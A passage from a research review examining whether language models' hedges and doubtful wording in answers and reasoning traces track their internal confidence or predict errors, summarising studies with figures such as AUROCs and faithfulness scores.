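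More recent evidence suggests that repetition is a poor guide to difficulty. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on puzzles that involve combining three to eight numbers to reach a target. As the puzzles got harder, verbatim loops fell from 13% of failures to 2%, so a monitor that counted loops would have rated the hardest puzzles as the least troublesome. At every level, most failures (57–68%) were plausible-looking solutions containing a mistake. In one case DeepSeek-R1, asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, produced an expression equal to 0.6 and gave its value as 0.3.

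### Learned convention

People often write "I think" before a claim they haven't checked, and a model trained to predict their text should learn to write it where they would. But people and models are unsure about different things. People usually hedge about a medical prognosis, for example, and a model could copy that caution even if it gave the same prognosis in every sample.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and prompted them to express how sure they were. In Japanese, whose speakers commonly hedge, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak ones such as "I think". In Mandarin, whose speakers more often stress certainty, 80% were strong. The model's wording differed far more between the two languages than its accuracy, which was 77% in Japanese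 and 76% in Mandarin. The example phrases in the prompts came from speakers of each language, which may account for some of the difference in wording.

Convention could still link hedges to the model's own state if the model had learned to hedge when its own answer was unsettled. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the internal source of expressed doubt in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models factual questions and had a larger model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They then took the hidden states at the end of the questions that drew the most and least doubtful answers, and subtracted one average from the other:

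r = mean h(doubtful) − mean h(confident)

Adding a multiple of the direction r to the models' hidden states made their answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them less doubtful. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

The direction controls how doubtful a model sounds, but the model may still sound doubtful at the wrong times. To check, Ji and colleagues compared expressed doubt with semantic entropy. The correlation averaged between 0.28 and 0.34 for the three small models and 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B. Refusals account for some of the weakness, because a model that answers "I don't know" in every sample has high expressed doubt but zero semantic entropy. Llama-3.1-8B refused 43% of the questions in one set, where the correlation was 0.05, and 5% in another, where it was 0.59. But refusals don't explain all of the weakness, since Mistral-7B refused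 only 6% of the questions in a third set and its correlation there was still 0.24.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built directions from words instead of answers. For each word in a list of doubt words, they worked out which change to the hidden state would make a model more likely to write it. They did the same for certainty words, then took the difference between the two average changes. This gave four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Pushing a model's hidden states along them could make it hesitate even on simple questions. The direction that Ji and colleagues found is therefore probably not the only one that can change expressed doubt.

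The hidden state's position along these directions also helped to identify wrong answers. Among answers of similar length, average next-token entropy alone had AUROCs of 0.66, 0.69 and 0.63 in three reasoning models. Adding the hidden state's position raised them to 0.68, 0.71 and 0.68. Braun and colleagues measured this position after the model had finished its reasoning trace, and none of their baselines counted the doubt words in that trace, so some of the gain may come from doubt already expressed in the text.

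Expressed confidence may also depend on something other than token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied the confidence ratings that models give on request. In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden state at the line break just after an answer contained information about the rating before the request for one appeared. Replacing that state with one from a question the model had rated with low confidence lowered the rating, although the question and answer were unchanged. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, whereas the hidden state explained 38%. If hedges work like these ratings, they could correlate only weakly with next-token entropy and still be linked to some other internal estimate.

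That estimate need not be accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Base could predict both its accuracy and its stated confidence, but along nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). The two readings could still be correlated across questions. But because the directions are separate, a prompt or further training could change how confident the model sounds without changing what its hidden states contain about its accuracy. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, also found that the confidence behind a given hedge varies between tasks.

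### Trained style

After learning to predict text, most chat models go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that earn high rewards. If raters dislike hedges, or the reward model gives hedged answers lower rewards, the chat model can learn to leave hedges out even when it is uncertain.

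In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after preference training. The earlier versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and the later ones expressed certainty more often. A reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. The evidence that human raters also dislike hedging is weaker. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have favoured plain statements over emphatic ones.

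Experiments on reward models can rule out differences in quality by keeping the answer the same. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models scored the same answer higher when a higher confidence rating followed it, whether or not raters had preferred that answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers without changing their content. All five models gave wrong answers lower scores when the hedge was added. When only the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

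Fein and colleagues then removed the direction associated with hedging from the reward models' hidden states. Afterwards, each model tended to score the direct version higher on questions where it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and the hedged version higher where it could not. The reward models evidently had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general penalty on hedging had outweighed it.

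Such a penalty makes hedges rarer, but the remaining ones could still be informative. If a model hedges only when its doubt passes some threshold, the penalty might raise that threshold, so each remaining hedge would indicate greater doubt. If training instead suppresses hedging phrases regardless of the model's state, the remaining ones might mean little. In the nine deployed models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 32% of answers with hedges were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. The hedges therefore still carried some information, although the models may just have hedged more on harder questions.

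Reasoning models also learn from outcome rewards, which depend on whether the final answer is right. As Guan and colleagues point out, the usual scheme gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of failure. If a model's chance of success is p, an attempt earns p on average and an admission earns nothing, so it never pays to give up. They changed the rewards to +1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt then earns

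p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5, so giving up pays better on problems the model would usually get wrong. New rewards alone would have had little effect, because the models almost never gave up and so had few admissions to learn from. The researchers therefore also rewrote failed attempts as admissions and trained on those. The rate of futile reasoning, their term for plausible but wrong attempts at problems beyond a model's ability, fell from 65.5% to 7.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% in Qwen3-14B, with performance on the puzzles preserved. A model's failure to admit difficulty may therefore reflect how it was rewarded more than how certain it was.

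### What each route predicts

Each route predicts something different when the model, prompt or training changes:

| Change | Symptom | Learned convention | Trained style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Loops give way to plausible errors | Hedging follows human habits more closely | Depends on the rewards |
| Same question in another language | Little change if ability is the same | Hedging follows the customs of that language | Depends on which languages the training covered |
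| Request to express doubt | Loops and inventions continue | More hedges, where people would use them | Suppressed hedges return |
| New rewards for hedging | Errors continue unless ability improves | Old habits persist where the rewards don't apply | Hedging changes without a change in ability |

These are tendencies, and more than one route can affect the same sentence. For instance, a model may learn to hedge from people and then lose most of its hedges in preference training. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens. Only 5% of the answers they collected with an ordinary prompt expressed any degree of certainty or uncertainty, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for it. A plain answer to an ordinary prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model was certain.

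A model might hedge because it is uncertain, or because people usually hedge on that kind of question. Hedges could correlate with errors in either case, because the questions people hedge on may also be hard for the model. Comparing two models that lack different pieces of knowledge would help separate these explanations. Given the same questions and prompt, the models should hedge on different questions if their hedges follow their own uncertainty, and on largely the same questions if they are copying human habits.

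## Do hedges in answers match the model's own confidence?

Sampling consistency, the agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question, is one way to check a hedge. If a model writes "It's probably the Danube" and then names the Danube in 14 of 20 further answers, "probably" matches its confidence. If it names the Danube all 20 times, the hedge was unnecessary.

### Scoring an answer's faithfulness

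Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a score. They split an answer into claims and give each claim two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how probable a reader would think the claim is, judging only from the wording. Confidence is the claim's sampling consistency, based on 20 further answers. A language model judges both. The score depends on the gap between them, averaged over the claims in the answer:

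faithfulness = 1 − mean |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "The Danube is probably longer than the Dnieper, and it flows into the Black Sea." Readers take "probably" to mean about 0.7, and the second claim has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1. If 12 of the 20 resampled answers agree about the length and all 20 agree about the sea, the confidences are 0.6 and 1. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and faithfulness is 0.95. Without "probably", the first gap would be 0.4 and faithfulness would fall to 0.80. Moving "probably" to the second claim would make the gaps 0.4 and 0.3 and faithfulness 0.65, so a misplaced hedge can score worse than no hedge.

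A simple average of faithfulness over many answers would be misleading. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every claim, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which could be 0.95 on easy questions. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten confidence bands and weight each band equally, which gives a model that never hedges a score of about 0.5.

They describe 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores the model's confidence, and later papers repeat this. That baseline is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But if a model's confidence covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and it called every claim "about even", it would be off by only 0.25 on average and score about 0.75. A model can therefore get a moderate score by hedging every claim the same way.

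Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well the hedging in their answers matched their confidence. When the prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Yet on PopQA, a set that includes many obscure people and works, no model's average confidence exceeded about 0.8. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but 18 of the 20 results with such prompts stayed below 0.60. The models hedged some claims that they repeated consistently, and didn't hedge some that changed from one answer to the next.

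Newer models do somewhat better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best current models at 0.5 to 0.7. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues averaged a revised version of the score over ten datasets. GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging.

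Both the decisiveness and the confidence measures in this score are open to question. Scoring decisiveness assumes that readers agree on what a hedge means, but in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% confidence to one reader and 70% to another. They collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 sentences written by language models at various levels of confidence. Even where the raters broadly agreed, GPT-5 using Yona and colleagues' judging method typically missed their average by about 17 points out of 100, while a small model trained on human ratings missed by about 7. The choice of confidence measure also matters. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found that three estimators gave divergent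 results for the same reasoning traces.

### Do models use hedges consistently on their own terms?

A model could get a low faithfulness score simply because it uses hedges differently from its readers. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its answers were highly consistent, the word would mislead a stranger but would be informative to anyone who had learned the model's habits. Liu and Cohan tested whether models have such habits. For each hedge E, they calculated what they call marker internal confidence, the average confidence of the sentences that contain it:

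MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s)

The sum runs over the S sentences in which the model used E on a given dataset. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences whose confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the marker internal confidence of "I think" is 0.6. Each sentence's confidence again comes from 20 resampled answers, and an answer that neither supports nor contradicts the sentence counts as half.

They calculated these averages for 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3 and Llama, on 11 datasets. The datasets included questions about obscure facts and school science, and tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They included only hedges that appeared at least ten times and left out sentences with more than one hedge.

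The main test used a hedge's average confidence on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. If "I think" averages 0.6 and a new "I think" sentence has a confidence of 0.8, the error is 0.2. Across models, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 when the new questions came from the same dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. By comparison, guessing 0.5 for every sentence would give an average error of 0.25 if confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

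If a model's confidence is close to 0.9 in nearly every sentence, any word will appear to predict it well, so a small error doesn't prove that the hedge carried any information. The two newest Gemini models had some of the smallest errors across datasets, 0.12 and 0.13, but their average confidence also varied the least from one hedge to another. Larger models within a family tended to have smaller errors, but their hedges were no easier to tell apart by confidence.

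The averages for Qwen3-32B show both problems:

| Hedge | PopQA (obscure facts) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Within each dataset, the hedges ranked by confidence in roughly the order an English speaker would expect. But "possibly" on a science question went with much higher confidence than "probably" on an obscure fact, so a reader who didn't know the kind of question would learn little from the word. In eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a given hedge correlated at 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so a hedge's meaning depended partly on how difficult the task was for the model.

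Even within one dataset, confidence varied a lot among sentences with the same hedge. On PopQA, the standard deviation was 0.18 for "probably" and 0.16 for "possibly", about as large as the difference between their averages. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, a random "probably" sentence would have higher confidence than a random "possibly" sentence about three times in four. Most pairs of hedges had averages closer together than these two.

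Qwen3-32B wrote, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the sentence had a confidence of 1.00, although sentences with "uncertain" averaged 0.35 on that dataset. This may be partly due to how confidence was measured, because other answers can't easily contradict a sentence that claims so little.

### Why the ranking of hedges looked stable

Models seemed to keep their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but this depended largely on counting sentences with no hedge as a category of their own. Liu and Cohan measured the similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. With the no-hedge category included, the correlation was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash. When they removed it, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.33 and 0.03.

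Suppose, for example, that on one dataset a model's confidence is highest with no hedge, followed by "probably", "might" and "possibly". On another, the order is no hedge, "possibly", "probably", "might". The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.4, but it falls to −0.5 without the unhedged sentences. The positive correlation came entirely from both datasets ranking unhedged sentences first.

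The exceptions were Qwen3-1.7B, where the correlation hardly changed, and Llama-3.3-70B, where it rose from 0.68 to 0.80. A stable order is therefore possible, but for most models, whether a sentence contained a hedge was a more reliable sign of confidence than which hedge it contained. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the faithfulness score that "possibly" and "very likely" stand for different levels of confidence.

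Telling models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty didn't help. When Liu and Cohan tried this on four models, the averages for different hedges moved closer together in all four.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

In the main experiment, models were instructed to convey their uncertainty by "precisely hedging" the answer, with at most one hedge per sentence. The results therefore describe how models hedge on request. The instruction may lead a model to hedge sentences it would otherwise have stated plainly, which would bring the averages for hedged and unhedged sentences closer together. Spontaneous hedges could be more selective and so more informative, or less informative if they mostly follow human habit.

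Zhou and colleagues found that such hedges are rare, which makes them hard to study, and the models that Yona and colleagues tested produced none. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did find some in *Wrong with Confidence*. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and asked only for accurate and concise answers. They also asked each question with its subject removed, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

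The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Hedges therefore gave some warning of errors, but most wrong answers had none, and the AUROC for predicting errors from hedges was only 0.56. The researchers did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so a broader definition might have caught more errors.

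The questions with missing subjects are more informative, because a model that answers one has to guess whom or what the question is about. About a third of the time, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it. Asking for clarification was a much clearer sign of difficulty than any change in the wording of an answer.

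This study compares hedges with correctness, so its evidence about internal confidence is indirect. The service that ran the models didn't return token probabilities, and the researchers dropped their plan to test consistency by repeating questions. A model could have been confident in a wrong subject, and the lack of a hedge would then match its confidence. Even so, a user couldn't have told from the text that the answer was a guess.

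### Hedges compared with other estimates

Hedges on request look more useful when the comparison is with other ways of predicting errors. Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared them with a confidence number that the model gives when asked. The table shows AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The last row is the plain average of the ten models they tested:

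| Model | Hedges, ordinary prompt | Hedges on request | Number on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Average of ten | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On average, asking for hedges worked about as well as asking for a number, although the better method varied widely between models. Both did worse than a measure based on semantic entropy, which requires several answers per question and averaged 0.73 on the eight models for which it was calculated. With an ordinary prompt, hedges averaged 0.56, the same as in the study by Sadi and colleagues.

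Some of these figures reflect refusals as well as hedges, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as zero confidence. A model that declined the questions it would have got wrong could score well without hedging any answer. Calibration, which they measured without refusals, also improved. Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20 when the prompt asked for hedges, compared with 0.49 when it gave numbers. GPT-5's error hardly changed, though its hedges became more reliable when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens before answering.

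In their earlier survey of uncertainty measures, Tao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for hedges. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a demanding set of multiple-choice questions. In a single prompt, they asked each model for brief reasoning, an answer with suitable hedges, and a numerical confidence level. A second language model scored how uncertain each response sounded. That score was better calibrated than either the stated confidence or the token probabilities, and it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

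Part of the advantage may come from failures to follow instructions rather than from hedges. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to rate such responses as highly uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the ratings raised the score. Other features of the responses may have affected the judge's ratings too.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need a prompt to express it. Their results are consistent with this, but show only that models' hedges predict errors when the prompt asks for hedging. A model could produce such hedges by hedging on questions that look hard, whether or not it was uncertain of its own answer. This would also explain why hedges can predict errors fairly well but correspond only loosely to sampling consistency.

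### Training models to hedge faithfully

Training might fix a poor match between hedges and confidence. Eikema and colleagues developed a method for this that they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They measured how much each answer agreed with the other nine, then chose a hedge to match that level of agreement from the same scale of probability words they used for scoring. A second model worked the hedge into the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the results.

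Training raised OLMo2-13B's faithfulness on new PopQA questions from 0.52 to 0.78 with an ordinary prompt. The untrained model reached only 0.58 when asked to hedge. The gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The trained model could also phrase its answers oddly. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, which was faithful to its low confidence.

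A score of 0.78 is not strong evidence by itself, since calling every claim "about even" would score roughly 0.75. But the model's replies did vary with the question. For example, it called Woody Allen "very likely" to be the director of *Anything Else*. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues later applied the same method to two other models and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. The average score rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. Most of the improvement was on factual questions like those used in training.

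Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 200 SimpleQA questions, each with 40 sentences hedged to match the model's semantic uncertainty. With an ordinary prompt, the AUROC of the model's hedges for predicting correctness rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on other SimpleQA questions and from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. On NQ-Open, the trained model's hedges predicted correctness as well as semantic uncertainty itself did, without the need to sample several answers.

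The best transfer so far comes from the method that Liu, Caciularu and colleagues developed, which uses reinforcement learning. The model gives a confidence score with each sentence and earns a reward when the score is close to its sampling consistency. It also predicts how faithful its scores will be. Its accuracy in doing so is

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If a response is more faithful than average for its question, the researchers multiply the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. When the model predicts 0.9 and the true figure is 0.5, Z is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2.

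They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on the same ten datasets. The average faithfulness of the confidence scores rose from 0.60 to 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 in Qwen3-8B, with no loss of accuracy. The self-prediction mattered most for transfer to other datasets. Without it, Qwen3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.75 on PopQA but averaged only 0.51 across the datasets. Training on mathematics or on spotting false answers instead of PopQA still gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81.

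Liu and colleagues also plotted expressed confidence against sampling consistency, and their models were about equally faithful at every level. This suggests that their high average did not come from a fixed, middling level of confidence. Such a fixed level could again produce a high average, especially if a model's true confidence covered a narrow range. Models trained by the method of Eikema and colleagues were less faithful where confidence was low.

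In this system, however, the trained model produces numbers, and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer with hedges to match. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 and 0.83 after the rewriting. The result shows that a model can learn to report its consistency as a number and that another model can put that number into words. It doesn't show that the first model's own hedges contained the same information before training.

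### A hidden state revealed, or a new report?

Training probably creates a connection between hedges and confidence rather than bringing out one the model already had. Eikema and colleagues took the link between words and confidence from research on human readers, and their method also worked with other sets of hedges and with numbers. The choice of words would probably matter more if training were recovering a meaning the model already gave them.

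The inconsistency that the model learned to report existed before training. The labels came from the untrained model's own answers, and training left the mix of those answers largely unchanged. The model was already inconsistent about who directed *Two of Us*, but its wording didn't show it. It is less certain that the uncertainty reported after reinforcement learning existed beforehand, because that training also rewarded correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, so the training changed the model's answers as well as how it reported its confidence.

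It is also unclear what a trained model bases its hedges on. It might use hidden states that reflect how unsettled its answer is, or it might have learned to say "unlikely" about obscure names, since models tend to be inconsistent about obscure people. A rule about names is unlikely to explain the reinforcement learning results, because they transfer from trivia to mathematics, but mathematics problems also have visible signs of difficulty that a model could use. One way to help separate these possibilities is to keep the question fixed and check whether the hedge changes with the answer.

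Hedges can also be informative without reporting the model's state. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate the confidence of a finished answer, adjust the estimate using a record of which earlier answers were right, and have an editing model insert hedges to match. The method improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit it. One of their measures, which they call "faithfulness", compares the wording with the truth rather than with the model's own confidence. If a model's most confident answers are right only 60% of the time, the system will hedge them accordingly, even those the model would repeat in every sample. Those hedges would be unfaithful by the standard of Yona and colleagues, even though they would give the reader a better idea of how far to trust the answer.

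## Do doubtful words and shifts of tone in reasoning predict errors?

Models rarely hedge in their answers unless a prompt asks them to, but their reasoning traces contain a lot of doubtful language. Training may explain part of the difference. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) points out that outcome rewards don't constrain the steps before the answer. A penalty on hedging may therefore affect the trace less than the answer. Traces are also much longer than answers, so a reader has more words to judge from.

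The most detailed study of those words is *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025). It used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two reasoning models whose full traces were available, on two sets of questions. The first was Omni-MATH, which has 4,428 mathematics problems. R1 solved 72.5% of them and Claude 69.1%. The second was 2,088 open-ended text questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many subjects. Each model answered only about 9% of these correctly.

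### How much hedging reveals about errors

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained a hedge. Their list came from research on human writing. It included verbs such as "might", "could" and "should", adverbs such as "perhaps", "probably" and "generally", and phrases such as "it seems that". Traces with more hedges led to wrong answers more often, but the relationship was weak:

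| Model and test | Correlation of hedging with accuracy | Variance explained | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | −0.24 | 5.8% | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | −0.14 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, HLE | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HLE | −0.04 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so even the strongest result, −0.24, means that hedging accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether R1's answers were right. The weakest, −0.04, could be due to chance. The AUROCs are estimated from the correlations, assuming that hedging rates had a roughly bell-shaped distribution among both right and wrong answers.

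The correlations exaggerate the difference between the two tests. When 91% of answers are wrong, accuracy varies so little that even a useful feature can have only a small correlation with it. For R1, the correlation on HLE is less than half that on Omni-MATH, but the estimated AUROC falls only from 0.65 to 0.60.

Hedging differed more between the tests than these correlations might suggest. The median trace had a hedge in about 10% of its sentences on Omni-MATH and about 20% on HLE. The models failed more often on HLE, but the tests also cover different subjects. An explanation in biology or history will probably contain "usually" and "generally" more often than an algebraic derivation, however sure the model is. Comparing Omni-MATH with only the mathematics questions in HLE would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject.

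### Why "guess" was a better sign than "perhaps"

The researchers also looked at individual words, without deciding in advance which ones expressed doubt. They took every word that appeared in at least 300 traces for each model and test, and calculated

relative accuracy = accuracy of traces containing the word ÷ average accuracy

A value of 1 means that the word made no difference. On Omni-MATH, R1's traces containing "guess" had a relative accuracy of 0.42, so only about 30% of them ended in a right answer, compared with 72.5% overall. Other words on the same test gave these results:

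| Word | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| certain | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| could | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| on | 0.93 | 0.94 |

"Guess" and "stuck" predicted R1's errors so well partly because they describe the state of the attempt. A trace is likely to contain "guess" when the model hasn't derived its answer, and "stuck" when an approach has failed. Many words on the standard hedge list have other uses in mathematics, as in "we may assume" or "relatively prime", and counting those uses makes the list a weaker predictor. But for Claude, "probably" was at least as strong a sign of error as "guess", so the advantage of "guess" and "stuck" over standard hedges depends on the model.

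The comparison also favours "guess" and "stuck" because the researchers picked them for their association with errors in this data, but fixed the hedge list in advance. The top words in such a search usually rank high partly by chance. On HLE, where right answers were few, the confidence interval for "stuck" reached 1 for both models.

Other words seem to reflect the subject of the question rather than the model's confidence. The 25 words most consistently associated with errors include "positions", "four" and "per", which don't express doubt. "Angle" was also associated with lower accuracy, perhaps because R1 solved 65% of the geometry problems in Omni-MATH but 78% of the algebra problems. "Equation", "solve" and "therefore" were associated with higher accuracy, which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attribute to the models' better results on the mathematics questions in HLE. R1 answered 9% of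 those correctly, compared with 2% of the chemistry questions. A detector trained on such words could rate a wrong algebra answer as more likely to be correct than a right chemistry answer.

Even the word "on" had a relative accuracy below 1. The measure depends only on whether a word appears in a trace, and longer traces, which were less accurate on Omni-MATH, contain more different words. Almost any word missing from some short traces will therefore seem to be associated with errors. The researchers conclude that signs of doubt are more informative than signs of confidence, because only "so" was associated with higher accuracy in all four cases, and that was probably chance. This way of measuring may have produced part of that difference.

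### Using the words as a warning

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict errors from the 25 words. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The network scored 0.35 on new Omni-MATH answers and 0.23 on new HLE answers. When they trained it on one test and used it on the other, it scored 0.24 and 0.26. But they had chosen words associated with errors on both tests, so even these last two results are not fully independent.

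A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It marks an answer as wrong if the trace contains any of the five words most closely associated with errors. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers from Omni-MATH, the rule caught 61% of the wrong ones and falsely flagged 31% of the right ones. At the models' actual accuracy, about 45% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 19% of the others, which could help someone decide which answers to check first. On HLE, about 94% of flagged answers would be wrong, but so would about 86% of the others, so an answer without these words would still probably be wrong.

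Both methods scored much higher than the models' stated confidence, which scored 0.07 on Omni-MATH and 0.09 on HLE. But the researchers converted each confidence rating into a prediction at random, so an answer with 90% confidence had a 90% chance of being marked right. Because the models were overconfident, this procedure marked nearly every answer as right. A cutoff chosen from the data, such as treating anything below 95% as suspect, might have done better.

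Both models date from early 2025. Their developers have since released several stronger generations, and newer models answer far more than 9% of HLE correctly. As accuracy on HLE rises towards the level these models reached on Omni-MATH, doubtful words might become better predictors of errors on HLE. But the words that predict errors in these models may not do so in newer ones, since R1 and Claude already differed on "guess".

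### Newer tests

More recent studies also find that the signal depends on the subject and the model. *CoRA* (2026) used surface features of reasoning traces to predict whether answers were right. Many AUROCs on medical and science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60. Prediction worked better in mathematics, particularly after training designed to align a model's confidence with its reasoning. For Qwen2.5, the AUROC on mathematics questions was 0.59 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.74 after the new method. Training can therefore change how informative the same surface features are.

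In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The models labelled teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons and briefly explained each label. Explanations of wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could". These explanations were justifications written for a reader, not reasoning traces. Some kinds of remark are also harder to label, and explaining those labels may call for more cautious wording even when the label is right.

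Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared open-weight reasoning models' attempts at the same visual puzzles, which removes differences in subject, and also controlled for the model and the length of the trace. Wrong traces contained 0.43 more hesitation markers per 1,000 characters than right ones. This suggests that the link between hesitation and error is not only due to some puzzles being harder than others. But the markers were largely words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", which are closer to self-correction than to hedging, and each model attempted each puzzle only once. On a second task, reasoning about relationships, wrong traces were more repetitive and used a narrower vocabulary, but each model made only five to eight errors, too few to say much about hedging.

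The evidence from 2026 is thin on the most important case, because none of these three studies examined full reasoning traces from that year's leading models.

### Can a reader recover a model's confidence?

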